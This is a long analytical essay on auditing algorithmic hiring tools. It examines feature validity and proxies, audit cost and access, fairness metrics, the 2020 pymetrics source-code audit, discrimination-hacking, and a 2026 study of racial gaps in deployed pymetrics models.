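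The reviewer next examines predictive value. People who lived nearby were more likely to stay, with a correlation of 0.15 between living nearby and staying. The reviewer should check that this also holds within each group. Here it does, with a difference of about 13 percentage points among both white and Black employees. But if 70 percent of white employees and 55 percent of Black employees had stayed regardless of distance, the bottom row would still show 65 percent of nearby employees and 60 percent of the others staying. Distance would then be only a proxy for race, and the gap would appear because a larger share of the nearby employees were white.

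A feature may also repeat what the model already has. Suppose the rest of the assessment correlates at 0.30 with staying and at 0.20 with living nearby. The share of the variation in staying that the two predict together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ is the assessment's correlation with staying, r₂ is the correlation between living nearby and staying, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two predictors. This gives (0.09 + 0.0225 − 0.018) / 0.96, or about 0.098. Without distance the figure was 0.09. Adding the feature therefore raises the variation explained from 9 percent to 9.8 percent.

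The reviewer can test how well distance predicts race by guessing "white" for every employee nearby and "Black" for everyone else. These guesses are right for 260 of the 400 employees, or 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The correlation between distance and race is 0.30, twice as strong as the correlation between distance and staying.

The last step is to find out what the company would lose without the feature. The vendor runs both versions on the same 100 white and 100 Black applicants and passes the top 88 each time. With distance, 50 white and 38 Black applicants pass, for an impact ratio of 0.76. Without it, 47 and 41 pass, and the ratio is 0.87. On these figures, the company could expect about 79 of every 100 people it hires to stay a year if it uses distance, and about 78 if it doesn't.

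One additional person in a hundred seems too small a gain to justify that disparity, so the company should drop the feature. It could instead ask every applicant whether they can reliably arrive for the shift, or change the start time to when the buses run. The reviewer should then repeat the guessing test with all the remaining features together, because a postcode or school name may carry much of the same information.

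A reviewer might accept typing speed as a feature in a model that screens applicants for medical transcription, because a model without it might pass people who can't keep up. Speed may well be related to age, and a timed test can disadvantage people with some disabilities, so the reviewer would check that the required speed matches the actual workload and that applicants can use any equipment the staff can use. Typing speed would be much harder to defend in a sales assessment that recorded it in the background while applicants answered questions, even if it correlated with managers' ratings.

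### Who can afford this

Raji and colleagues describe the audit process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and that work costs money. A summary of research on AI auditors by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists cost and companies' willingness to take part as two major obstacles. Most of the 18 vendors studied in 2019 were small. Sloane and colleagues would add social scientists, psychologists and historians of science to the lawyers and data scientists who already do this work, which would make the review more expensive.

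One way to save money on a review is to match the effort to the stakes. Raji and colleagues allow for a lighter version of their process, and compare two imaginary products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens families for child abuse. A hiring assessment is closer to the second, so this approach saves less money than it might seem to. Kazim and colleagues suggest that a simple filter at an early stage of hiring is probably low-risk, while a tool that chooses people for final interviews needs closer inspection. That seems doubtful, because an early filter often rejects the most people, and no recruiter may ever look at them.

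A second way to save money is to reuse the vendor's own work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' experience of auditing under New York City's law, distinguishes testing a system directly from verifying tests the company has already done. In the second approach, the auditor checks evidence the company submits, for example by watching an employee repeat a calculation. This is more practical for a company with hundreds of algorithms, though the authors accept that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping.

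Farley and Lansang (2025), who want governments to require audits by professional auditors, reject the view that auditing is merely an added cost of business. Their case is easier to accept for vendors that keep records from the start. A vendor that validates its assessment properly already needs a job analysis, a defined target and a description of the sample. If it kept none of these, the auditors or the product team have to reconstruct them. Customized assessments still require extra work, because the vendor can reuse its explanation of a question for many clients but has to justify the target and the training sample for each one.

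### Trade secrets and levels of access

Vendors often treat their models and training data as trade secrets. Raji and colleagues note that outside auditors can therefore see only a system's outputs, and they propose internal auditing partly as a solution. But they acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests. According to Sloane and colleagues, internal auditors have better access than external auditors but less credibility. External auditors paid by the vendor may also have a conflict of interest.

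Kazim and colleagues describe a range of auditor access, from black-box, where the auditor can observe the system only indirectly, to white-box, where the auditor sees what the developer sees. They recommend more access for riskier systems and place recruitment among the high-risk uses. Two of them co-founded a company that sells AI audits, so they have a commercial interest in thorough auditing, but matching access to risk is reasonable.

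Much of a pipeline review doesn't require the model's code and weights, which vendors guard most closely. For the sales assessment, a reviewer with black-box access could submit invented answers and see how the score changes. This could show that the reaction-time game strongly affects the score, but not why the vendor included it. With anonymized scores and ratings for each group, the reviewer could test differential validity. Design documents and interviews would explain the choice of target and the exclusions. The reviewer would need the code and weights mainly to compare alternative versions of the model and to confirm that the model in use matches the documents.

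Auditors can also examine confidential material without publishing it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that financial auditors get extensive access to a company's internal records and keep them confidential. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes publishing the criteria, whether the system met each one and the auditor's opinion, without releasing all the evidence.

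None of this helps if the vendor refuses access. Neither the Barcelona agency nor Galdón-Clavell had access to TalentClue's matching rules or any fairness tests it had done, even though the agency was the customer. An employer has more bargaining power before it signs a contract, and could make reviewer access a condition of buying.

### The missing pass marks

Engineers who receive an audit report will want to know how much disparity is acceptable. Raji and colleagues raise this question but leave it open. They observe that safety engineers usually define a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, and suggest that something similar could be possible for ethical risks.

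Agreeing on a number is difficult partly because different measures can give opposite verdicts. Kazim and colleagues list six measures of bias. Three of them give very different impressions of the earlier example, in which a tool worked well for group A and selected people from group B at random:

- The impact ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.
- The equal opportunity difference compares qualified people's chances of selection. These were 72 percent in group A and 36 percent in group B, a gap of 36 percentage points.
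- The average odds difference combines that gap with the one for unqualified people, whose chances were 8 percent in group A and 36 percent in group B. Group B is 36 points behind on the first and 28 points ahead on the second, so the average is only −4 points.

The third figure looks almost perfect because the tool makes two large errors in opposite directions. A vendor free to choose its measure after seeing the results could report this one. The vendor should therefore have to name and justify its measures and limits before anyone runs the tests.

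*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out criteria that an auditor can mark as met or unmet. The company must, for example, define the dataset it tested, name someone accountable for disparate impact and complete a risk assessment. Such criteria make audits easier to compare, but many concern whether the company followed a process, so a company could meet them and still sell a tool that predicts performance badly. The authors also warn that companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, because little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass.

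Manheim and colleagues doubt that any fixed standard would last. Within about a year, for example, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images, so an audit standard written for the first version would soon have been inadequate. They propose a permanent board, similar to the bodies that oversee accounting and aviation, that would keep revising audit standards with input from the people affected. This argument is strongest for hiring tools built on general-purpose models that another company can change without asking the vendor. It applies less to the table's questions about the job, the target and the sample. A reviewer could have asked those about a paper test in 1978, because they don't depend on which model produces the score.

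## The 2020 source-code audit of pymetrics

In the summer of 2020, pymetrics, one of the 18 vendors in the 2019 survey, let four computer scientists from Northeastern University read its source code. This may have been the first published audit of an algorithm in which a company cooperated with outside investigators. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues reported their findings in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, which they wrote without pymetrics co-authors. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), written with four pymetrics employees, presents the findings again and explains how the company built its models.

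### How pymetrics built a model

A job analyst from pymetrics first asked the employer what the job involved and how it judged performance. The employer's high performers in that job, usually 50 to 100 people, then played twelve short games on a computer or phone. The games come from published psychological studies and can't be won or lost. They record how a person plays, and the version the auditors saw produced 64 features per player.

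A data scientist at pymetrics then assembled three sets of players:

- The in group was the employer's high performers.
- The out group was a random sample of past players, chosen to resemble the people likely to apply. It gave the model something to contrast the high performers with.
- The bias group was usually more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race, with each category equally represented. pymetrics used it only for testing.

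The model was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two sets of points. Each point was a player, and the two sets were the in group and the out group. Applicants scored higher the more their play resembled that of the high performers.

The software then searched through combinations of features. For each combination, it fitted a model, checked how well the model separated the two groups, and ran the bias group through it to calculate impact ratios. The data scientist could also remove features that correlated with sex or race, or adjust the best model by hand. If no model had both sufficient accuracy and an impact ratio of at least 0.8, pymetrics went back to the employer to redefine the job, choose different employees or find a better measure of performance. If that failed, pymetrics released no model.

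Pymetrics sorted applicants into three bands, typically divided at the 50th and 70th percentiles. The search used the impact ratio at the 70th percentile, and the final test covered both boundaries.

### Why the search changes features and not cut-offs

A much simpler way to equalize pass rates is to give each group its own cut-off. Suppose a model passes the top 30 percent of a bias group that is half men and half women. If 34 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women pass, the impact ratio is 0.76. Raising the men's cut-off and lowering the women's until 30 percent of each group passes would raise the ratio to 1.

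Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, US law has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to stop government employment offices from ranking applicants on an aptitude test only against others in their own racial group, as they had done in the 1980s.

The pymetrics search changes the test for everyone. If women in the bias group do worse on two features from one game, a model without those features might pass 32 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women, for a ratio of 0.88. Some applicants do worse under the new model and others do better, but a man and a woman who play identically get the same score.

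The legal distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the data scientist still chose the formula after looking at results by race and sex. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing how the results differed by race. One difference, probably an important one, is that pymetrics discarded its failing models before any applicant had taken the test, so nobody lost a result they had already earned.

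### Eight notebooks and five questions

pymetrics's data scientists worked in notebooks, files that combine code with notes and results, and filled in a fresh copy of a template for each client. The auditors received eight. One was the blank template. Six came from recent projects, five of which pymetrics picked at random and one of which it chose because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing. The eighth came with all the data from a completed project, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. Afterwards they watched a data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the company really worked this way.

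| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories |
| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | Checked the code and training data | No |
| Can a client trick the process into releasing a biased model? | Supplied manipulated data | They could not find a way |
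| Could a careless or malicious employee release one? | Examined the review procedure | The safeguards were reasonable |
| Does the preparation of the data distort the bias test? | Ran experiments on missing data | Not substantially |

The training data contained no demographic information and no obvious proxies such as zip codes, but less obvious proxies are harder to rule out. Later in the audit, Wilson and colleagues compared men's and women's values on the 64 features and found statistically significant differences in 19 or 30 of them, depending on the test. With more than 10,000 players in the sample, differences could be statistically significant even if they are tiny, so a reviewer would still need to try predicting sex from all the features together to check whether they act as a proxy.

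### Trying to force a biased model

For the third question, the auditors imagined a client that wanted to keep hiring the same kind of people and was willing to cheat. Such a client could have only white men play the games, or have one employee play 50 times and invent performance records for 50 people. The auditors created fake training data with too many white men, as well as groups that were too small or had very unbalanced results.

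None of these manipulations produced a model that failed the four-fifths rule without the software flagging it. The search either found no acceptable model and stopped, or found one that satisfied the rule despite the manipulated data. The auditors counted both results as failed attacks. The defense works because the client supplies only the in group and can't change the bias group, and every path through the code leads to the bias test.

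However, an attack counted as successful only if the pass rates were unequal. A client that supplied data mostly from white men could still receive a model if similar shares of each group passed. The auditors did not test for differential validity, so the audit did not show whether that model would recognize a Black woman who would be good at the job.

A data scientist at pymetrics could skip the bias test and upload a biased model, because nothing in the notebook prevented it and the company's servers did not repeat the test. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions about where the data came from, which games the model used, how accurate it was and what share of each group passed. The data scientist had to copy in the figures by hand and justify in writing any significant departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist.

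The company could have automated much of this, but it wanted its staff to review their own work. The auditors thought the procedure made accidents unlikely and meant that two people would have to collude to release a biased model on purpose. In a pipeline review, the completed checklists could serve as part of a design history file.

### The missing-data experiment

The auditors covered data cleaning in the most detail. Players skip games, give up halfway or lose their connection, but the model needs a value for every feature. pymetrics removed players who had missed more than two games and filled the remaining gaps with the median among all players. The auditors asked whether these steps affected some groups more than others, and whether they could make a biased model look fair.

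The bias group from the completed project had 10,786 players, and 2,666 of them, about a quarter, lacked at least one value. Black players tended to have more missing values, and their pattern of missing features differed significantly from that of every other racial group. Because groups also differed in how they played, the overall median was a worse estimate of the missing values for some players than for others. Filling in many values with medians would also tend to give a player a middling score, a disadvantage if only the top 30 percent get the best rating.

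To measure how accurate the guesses were, the auditors randomly deleted between 10 and 50 percent of the values for the 8,120 players with complete data. They filled the gaps using seven methods and compared the results with the true values. One method used the median, and the other six predicted each missing value from the player's other values. Of those six, three used the most similar players, two used decision trees and one used a form of linear regression. A single decision tree did best, and the median did worst.

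This comparison may overstate how well the alternatives work. Players who were missing data from a game were usually missing most or all of its features, whereas deleting values at random generally leaves other features from the same game that can be used to predict the deleted ones.

A bad guess at a missing value matters only if it changes who passes. Using the bias group, the auditors retested the model pymetrics had built for this client, filling the gaps with each method in turn. The impact ratios hardly changed. The model satisfied the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, beyond the boundaries pymetrics normally used.

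For each method, they then built new models from the filled-in data and chose the one whose accuracy was closest to the original model's. This time the ratios differed visibly. The table shows four of the seven.

| Method of filling gaps | Features used | Accuracy | High performers recognized | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (the original model) | 44 | 72% | 75% | Starting point for comparison |
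| Average of five decision trees | 45 | 72% | 77% | Similar to the original |
| Single decision tree | 45 | 71% | 68% | Clearly higher at the 80th percentile |
| Five most similar players, equally weighted | 53 | 69% | 71% | Among the lowest |

The method of filling gaps therefore barely changed the test results for a finished model, but it did change which model the search produced. An auditor who only retested the finished model would have missed this. The results come from one client's data, and Wilson and colleagues warn that they may not generalize. Researchers at LMU Munich reported in 2024 that the same model can get vastly different fairness scores depending on how it is evaluated, so the stable ratios here may have been partly luck.

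The two accounts of this experiment don't quite match. In the report, the auditors suggest that the average of several trees may be the best choice, since it identified slightly more high performers at a similar impact ratio. The paper they wrote with pymetrics is slightly more favorable to the company. It says they found no alternative that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance, and it omits the figures.

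### What the auditors left out

Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question three of pymetrics's choices: its use of the four-fifths rule to define fairness, its racial and sex categories, and its decision to test models for bias after training instead of building fairness into the training. Frida Polli, who ran pymetrics, told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices failed it.

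The agreement also excluded intersectional groups, such as Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups take a test, and 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women pass. The pass rate is 40 percent for women and 50 percent for men, and it is also 40 percent for Black applicants and 50 percent for white applicants. Both impact ratios are 0.8, which satisfies the rule, but the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.6.

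pymetrics had been interested in looking at such combinations. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* explains that a vendor may choose a less accurate model to meet a federal standard, but that doing so to meet a standard regulators don't recognize could lead to a legal dispute. Since the Justice Department rejected the basis of the federal standard in June 2026, someone could make a similar argument against using the four-fifths rule itself.

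The audit also omitted questions that the auditors, as computer scientists, said they could not judge: whether the games measured real abilities, whether those abilities mattered at work, and whether another kind of assessment would be better. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its validation results, and they urged the company to publish it.

The auditors also did not examine the checks that pymetrics ran after deployment. pymetrics told them that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but Marketplace reported that researchers later found racial bias in the company's tool.

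The audit covered the manipulated training data, the missing values, the feature search and the checklist, none of which an outcome-only audit would have covered. The auditors examined all of these to find out whether they could affect the impact ratio. They did not ask why any of the 44 features in the client's model should predict good work, or whether the employer had chosen the right people as its high performers.

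Those questions matter here because of how the in group and out group differ. The employees played at their employer's request, while many past players had been applying for jobs. If people play differently when a job depends on it, a model could partly learn to recognize people who aren't under pressure. And because the out group wasn't a sample of the employer's weaker staff, a trait that good and bad salespeople share could separate the high performers from past players, but it wouldn't help the employer choose between two salespeople. The 72 percent accuracy in the experiment measures how well the model distinguished these two groups, not whether it identifies people who would do the job well. A model with either fault could have passed all five parts of the audit.

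### The vendor paid for the audit

pymetrics paid $104,465 for the audit, under a contract that Northeastern University signed in 2020. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, treat the resulting paper as an example of conflicted research. Their objections go beyond the money. Half of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, the company had a say in the scope, and it later advertised its product as "independently audited". They doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the findings had contradicted the company's claims. They also point to medicine, where company-funded studies can be methodologically sound and still favor the sponsor through selective publication and interpretation.

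The auditors had anticipated some of the concerns about taking money from pymetrics. The company paid the university the full amount as a grant before seeing the findings. It could read the report 30 days before publication, ask for the removal of trade secrets and start fixing problems, but it could not edit the conclusions. Wilson posted the contract and budget online in *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement in which he promised not to work for a competitor. The team also argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would work for nothing.

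These are good answers to the worry that pymetrics bought a favorable result. Brookings found the pymetrics audit much more thorough than one commissioned by HireVue, in which a consulting firm looked only at documents about a single assessment. It also noted that the academics had other sources of income, while the consultants depended on their clients.

The auditors told pymetrics nothing about their methods except that they might use synthetic data. But the work plan attached to the contract had already listed a training set made up entirely of white men as a possible experiment, so the company knew about that idea in advance. The auditors also assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith when it supplied the code and data, an assumption that Brookings thinks auditors should generally avoid.

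The agreed scope is a more serious problem. The contract protected the answers to the five questions but let pymetrics help choose the questions, and the excluded ones could have been the most damaging. The public may not notice such limits. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reported Polli saying that the team audited the tests to make sure they didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender. The auditors had confirmed the narrower claim that the standard process released only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule on pymetrics's own test data.

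Ryan Carrier, whose organization ForHumanity trains AI auditors, told HR Brew (2022) that reports like those from pymetrics and HireVue aren't audits. That seems too harsh for the pymetrics report, since the auditors read the code and tried to break the process. A better arrangement would let the vendor pay but have someone else, such as a regulator or a group of client companies, decide what the auditors examine.

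### Searching until a model passes

The other criticism concerns the search itself. In p-hacking, researchers try many analyses and publish only the one that reaches statistical significance, which is often a fluke. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes a similar problem with fairness, called discrimination-hacking. A developer tries many models and keeps one that looks fair on the test data, but part of its apparent fairness is luck and disappears when the model is deployed. The developer may do this deliberately or without realizing it.

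Suppose a model would in the long run pass 32 percent of white applicants and 24 percent of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.75. The developer tests it on 2,000 people from each group. There is roughly a 10 percent chance that the ratio in this sample will be 0.8 or higher, simply because of who happens to be in it. If the developer tries 20 such models and each has an independent 10 percent chance, the probability that at least one passes is

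1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

In practice the models share features and the developer tests them on the same people, so the chances are not independent. The true probability would be lower, but still well above 10 percent. The size of the test group matters too. With only 200 people from each group, a single model of this kind would pass about a third of the time.

Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem on loan data. They trained four types of model to give men and women similar approval rates, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. On Boston mortgage data, logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points between men and women, while the other types averaged 9 to 11 points. But in one of the ten divisions, logistic regression had the smallest gap of the four, at 6.7 points. A lender that reported only that division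 could present logistic regression as the fairest type.

In a second experiment, they trained models to predict income in California and tested them in Tennessee. The model with the smallest gap in California, 3.3 points, had a gap of 11.5 points in Tennessee, where another model did better. A larger test group would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not solve this problem if the people in it differ from those who apply.

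Both problems could affect pymetrics. Its software didn't fit models to the bias group, but it used the group both to guide the search and to run the final test. The group was also a sample of past players who had chosen to give their race and sex, not of applicants for the job in question. Somewhat reassuringly, pymetrics compared its records with those of four clients and found that people's willingness to disclose did not depend on their demographic group. The bias group's size also limits the role of luck, and testing on real applicants after release should catch models whose fairness doesn't last. The auditors relied on this later testing when they discussed whether the bias group was representative, although they had not examined the testing itself.

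Companies still have reason to search for fairer models. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a duty to do so, because there are almost always several models that perform equally well but affect groups differently. Emily Black is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible. A company will probably miss a fairer model if it never looks for one, but it should confirm any it finds on new data.

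*D-Hacking* recommends evaluating fairness figures like accuracy figures, by repeating tests on different splits of the data and reporting a margin of error. Developers would also record every analysis and commit to a testing procedure in advance. Regulators could keep and regularly update test data that developers never see. Pymetrics could have made a simple improvement by adding a second bias group that the search never used, drawn from the more than 600,000 past players it already had.

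## Deployed pymetrics models and the racial gaps that pooled figures hid

The auditors who read pymetrics's source code in 2020 saw how the company tested its models before release, but did not see how the models treated real applicants. In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues published results for 4,197,168 applications. About 3.4 million people submitted them between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Just over half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to software development and finance.

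Each application had a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, the same threshold pymetrics uses when it publishes results. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so they assumed that recruiters would rarely consider anyone the model hadn't recommended.

pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily. It could read the paper 30 days before publication and remove confidential information, but it couldn't veto the findings. The agreement also let the company start fixing problems during that time and have the fixes described in the paper, which describes none.

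### One set of records, two answers

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, above the 0.80 minimum set by the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar results.

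But people apply for a particular job at a particular company, and under the Uniform Guidelines adverse impact is assessed job by job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratios for each position. This can change the result completely, as an invented example with two positions shows.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 for Black applicants |
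| Position 2 | 30 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.55 for white applicants |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.95 for Black applicants |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, but their gaps run in opposite directions and nearly cancel out when the results are pooled. A Black applicant rejected for position 1 gains nothing from the high pass rate for position 2, which may be a job she doesn't want in another city.

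Pooling can also hide gaps that all run in the same direction, if the groups apply for different jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 3 | 90 of 100 | 119 of 170 | 0.78 |
| Position 4 | 40 of 100 | 9 of 30 | 0.75 |
| Both together | 130 of 200 | 128 of 200 | 0.98 |

Black applicants are accepted at lower rates in both positions. Their pooled rate looks fine because most of them applied for position 3, which accepts most applicants.

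### Correcting for hundreds of tests

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race.

With hundreds of positions to test, some gaps will look significant by chance. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 39 of 772 positions even if no model favored any group, although requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of these. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5 percent of flagged results, on average.

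Suppose an auditor tests ten positions and calculates the probability of such a gap arising by luck in each. The five smallest probabilities are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would flag five positions. With the correction, the auditor compares the smallest probability with 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/10 = 0.010, and so on. The third probability, 0.012, is the last one within its limit, which is 0.015, so the auditor flags only the three positions with the smallest probabilities.

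The correction made a large difference to the pymetrics results.

| Group | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
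| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The corrected figures are a better basis for claims about the vendor as a whole. But an employer checking its only position runs just one test, and Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcing the law.

Even the corrected figures may be slightly too high. In each position, the researchers compared a group with whichever group had the highest selection rate, and that rate is often highest partly by chance. The correction accounts for the number of positions but not for this choice of comparison group.

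### The size of the gaps

Only about a tenth of the tested positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, but those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 26 percent of their applications. About 31 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, incorrectly gives the 26 percent as a share of Black applicants.

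The 82 positions averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with roughly 200 across all the tested positions. This may be partly because a gap is easier to confirm in a large sample. Some positions with fewer applications probably had similar gaps that the test couldn't detect.

If the models had recommended Black applicants in the 82 positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications, or 29 in every 100, would have gone forward. The average gap in these positions was therefore about 29 percentage points, compared with a pooled gap of only 6 points between Black and white applicants. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 25 in every 100.

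In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says they found roughly the pattern of a model favoring one group for warehouse jobs and disfavoring it for finance jobs. But large gaps in the opposite direction, as in position 2 above, seem to have been rare, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Another 11,513 recommendations would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60 percent, slightly above the white rate. In the other positions, then, Black applicants probably either did about as well as white applicants or applied more often for jobs with high pass rates. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

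Pooling by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In business and financial jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, but 16 of the 115 positions had adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had overall ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and these were based on ten positions or fewer.

The researchers also tested the combinations of race and sex that the 2020 audit had excluded. About 44 percent of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase from 26 percent may come from the comparison itself, because dividing each race by sex creates more groups, which tends to raise the highest rate among them.

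Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, a higher share than would be expected if the models' decisions had been independent.

### The owner's silence and a later audit

Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Before the study, Harver had stated its position publicly in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, which presents an audit that the firm BABL AI completed in July 2025 for New York's law. Harver ran the tests on applicants from 2024, and BABL AI checked the work.

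The platform passed the audit. Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups, at 59.0 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for white applicants and 53.9 percent for Asian applicants. These people applied after the period covered by the 2026 study, so the models may have improved. But the audit again pooled results across models, and a group with the highest pooled rate can still fall below the four-fifths threshold in many positions. Race was unknown for 317,513 applicants, about two-thirds of the total.

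pymetrics tells readers that the findings show its tools are "fair and unbiased". BABL AI's report, published in the same document, states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

### Why models that passed their tests showed gaps in use

pymetrics said it released only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule on its test group, and the 2020 auditors found that its code applied the rule correctly. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how the company had developed the models in their data, so any explanation of the later gaps is inference.

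Bana suggests two causes to Smith but stresses that the study has no causal evidence. The first is that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons without popping them, and someone living in poverty may have learned to treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The second is that pymetrics trained each model on an employer's current staff, who may not have been very diverse.

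Either could explain why a model favors one group, but neither explains why the test before release missed it. A model that favored white players in the test group should have failed that test.

A more likely reason for the missed gaps is that the test group differed from the people who applied. Suppose that people with finance experience have a 70 percent chance of passing a certain model and everyone else has a 40 percent chance, whatever their race. In the test group, 30 percent of white players and 20 percent of Black players have this experience, so 49 percent of white players and 46 percent of Black players pass, a ratio of 0.94. Then a bank advertises a job, and 70 percent of the white applicants have finance experience, compared with 20 percent of the Black applicants. Now 61 percent of white applicants and 46 percent of Black applicants pass, and the ratio is 0.75. The same model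 now has adverse impact, even though people with the same experience still have the same chance of passing.

This may have mattered in practice, because the records list 555 pymetrics models for 1,746 positions, an average of about three positions per model. A test group that matched the applicants for one position might not have matched the applicants for another position using the same model.

Luck could also have contributed, since the software searched many models for one that passed. A difference in cut-offs is a weaker explanation, because pymetrics normally tested its models at the 50th percentile, its default boundary for a recommendation. That boundary appears to correspond to the score of 0.5 in the study. Some gaps may have been temporary, since pymetrics said it replaced models that failed in use. The study combined four years of applications, so its results don't show whether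 a gap in 2019 had disappeared by 2021.

Someone with access to the company's files could test these explanations.

| Possible cause | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| The test group differed from the applicants | Game data for both, to compare how they played |
| A model passed by luck | A list of every model the software tried, and new players for a retest |
| One model served several different jobs | The date and purpose of each test, and the positions that used the model |
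| Staff skipped or overrode a test | The completed notebooks and checklists |
| The company repaired the model later | A dated record of retests and replacements |

The selection rates would look the same whether the test group was wrong or staff skipped tests, but the remedies differ. The vendor would need a separate test for each applicant pool in the first case, and software that won't release an untested model in the second.

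### What the application records left out

Race was missing for about 60 percent of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't count those applicants and had to leave out positions with too few answers, so they expect to have underestimated total adverse impact. That seems reasonable for the total, but the gap in any one position could be larger or smaller than it appears if people who gave their race differed from those who didn't.

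The data also lacked any measure of validity, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models chose good employees or whether the people they rejected would have done the job well. A finding of adverse impact doesn't require this information, but the later steps of a disparate-impact case do. The researchers also couldn't look for a less discriminatory alternative, because they hadn't seen how the company built its models.

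Bana recommends that employers let a random sample of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they fare. That could supply some of the missing evidence on validity.

Many of the positions may fall outside US law. The data had no country for more than half of applicants, and the most common city was London. Auditors can use the four-fifths rule to measure a gap there, but that doesn't give a British applicant a claim under Title VII.

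Finally, the study recorded recommendations, not hiring decisions. The researchers cite evidence that when there are fewer applications, recruiters shortlist people from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31 percent of the time.

### The argument that inputs mislead

The 2026 results seem to support judging an algorithm mainly by its outcomes. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues for this in lending and extends the argument to other areas, including employment. The fallacy is the belief that a regulator can make an algorithm fair by controlling its inputs. Gillis examines three versions of this approach with a simulated lender, using real mortgage applications from Boston and simulated default rates.

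The first approach removes protected traits such as race or age. When a man complained that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's, Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis answers that other data can contain the same information. If older people shop differently and carry a different credit risk, a model trained on purchase histories can in effect infer a person's age. In the Boston data, she could predict age and marital status from the remaining variables.

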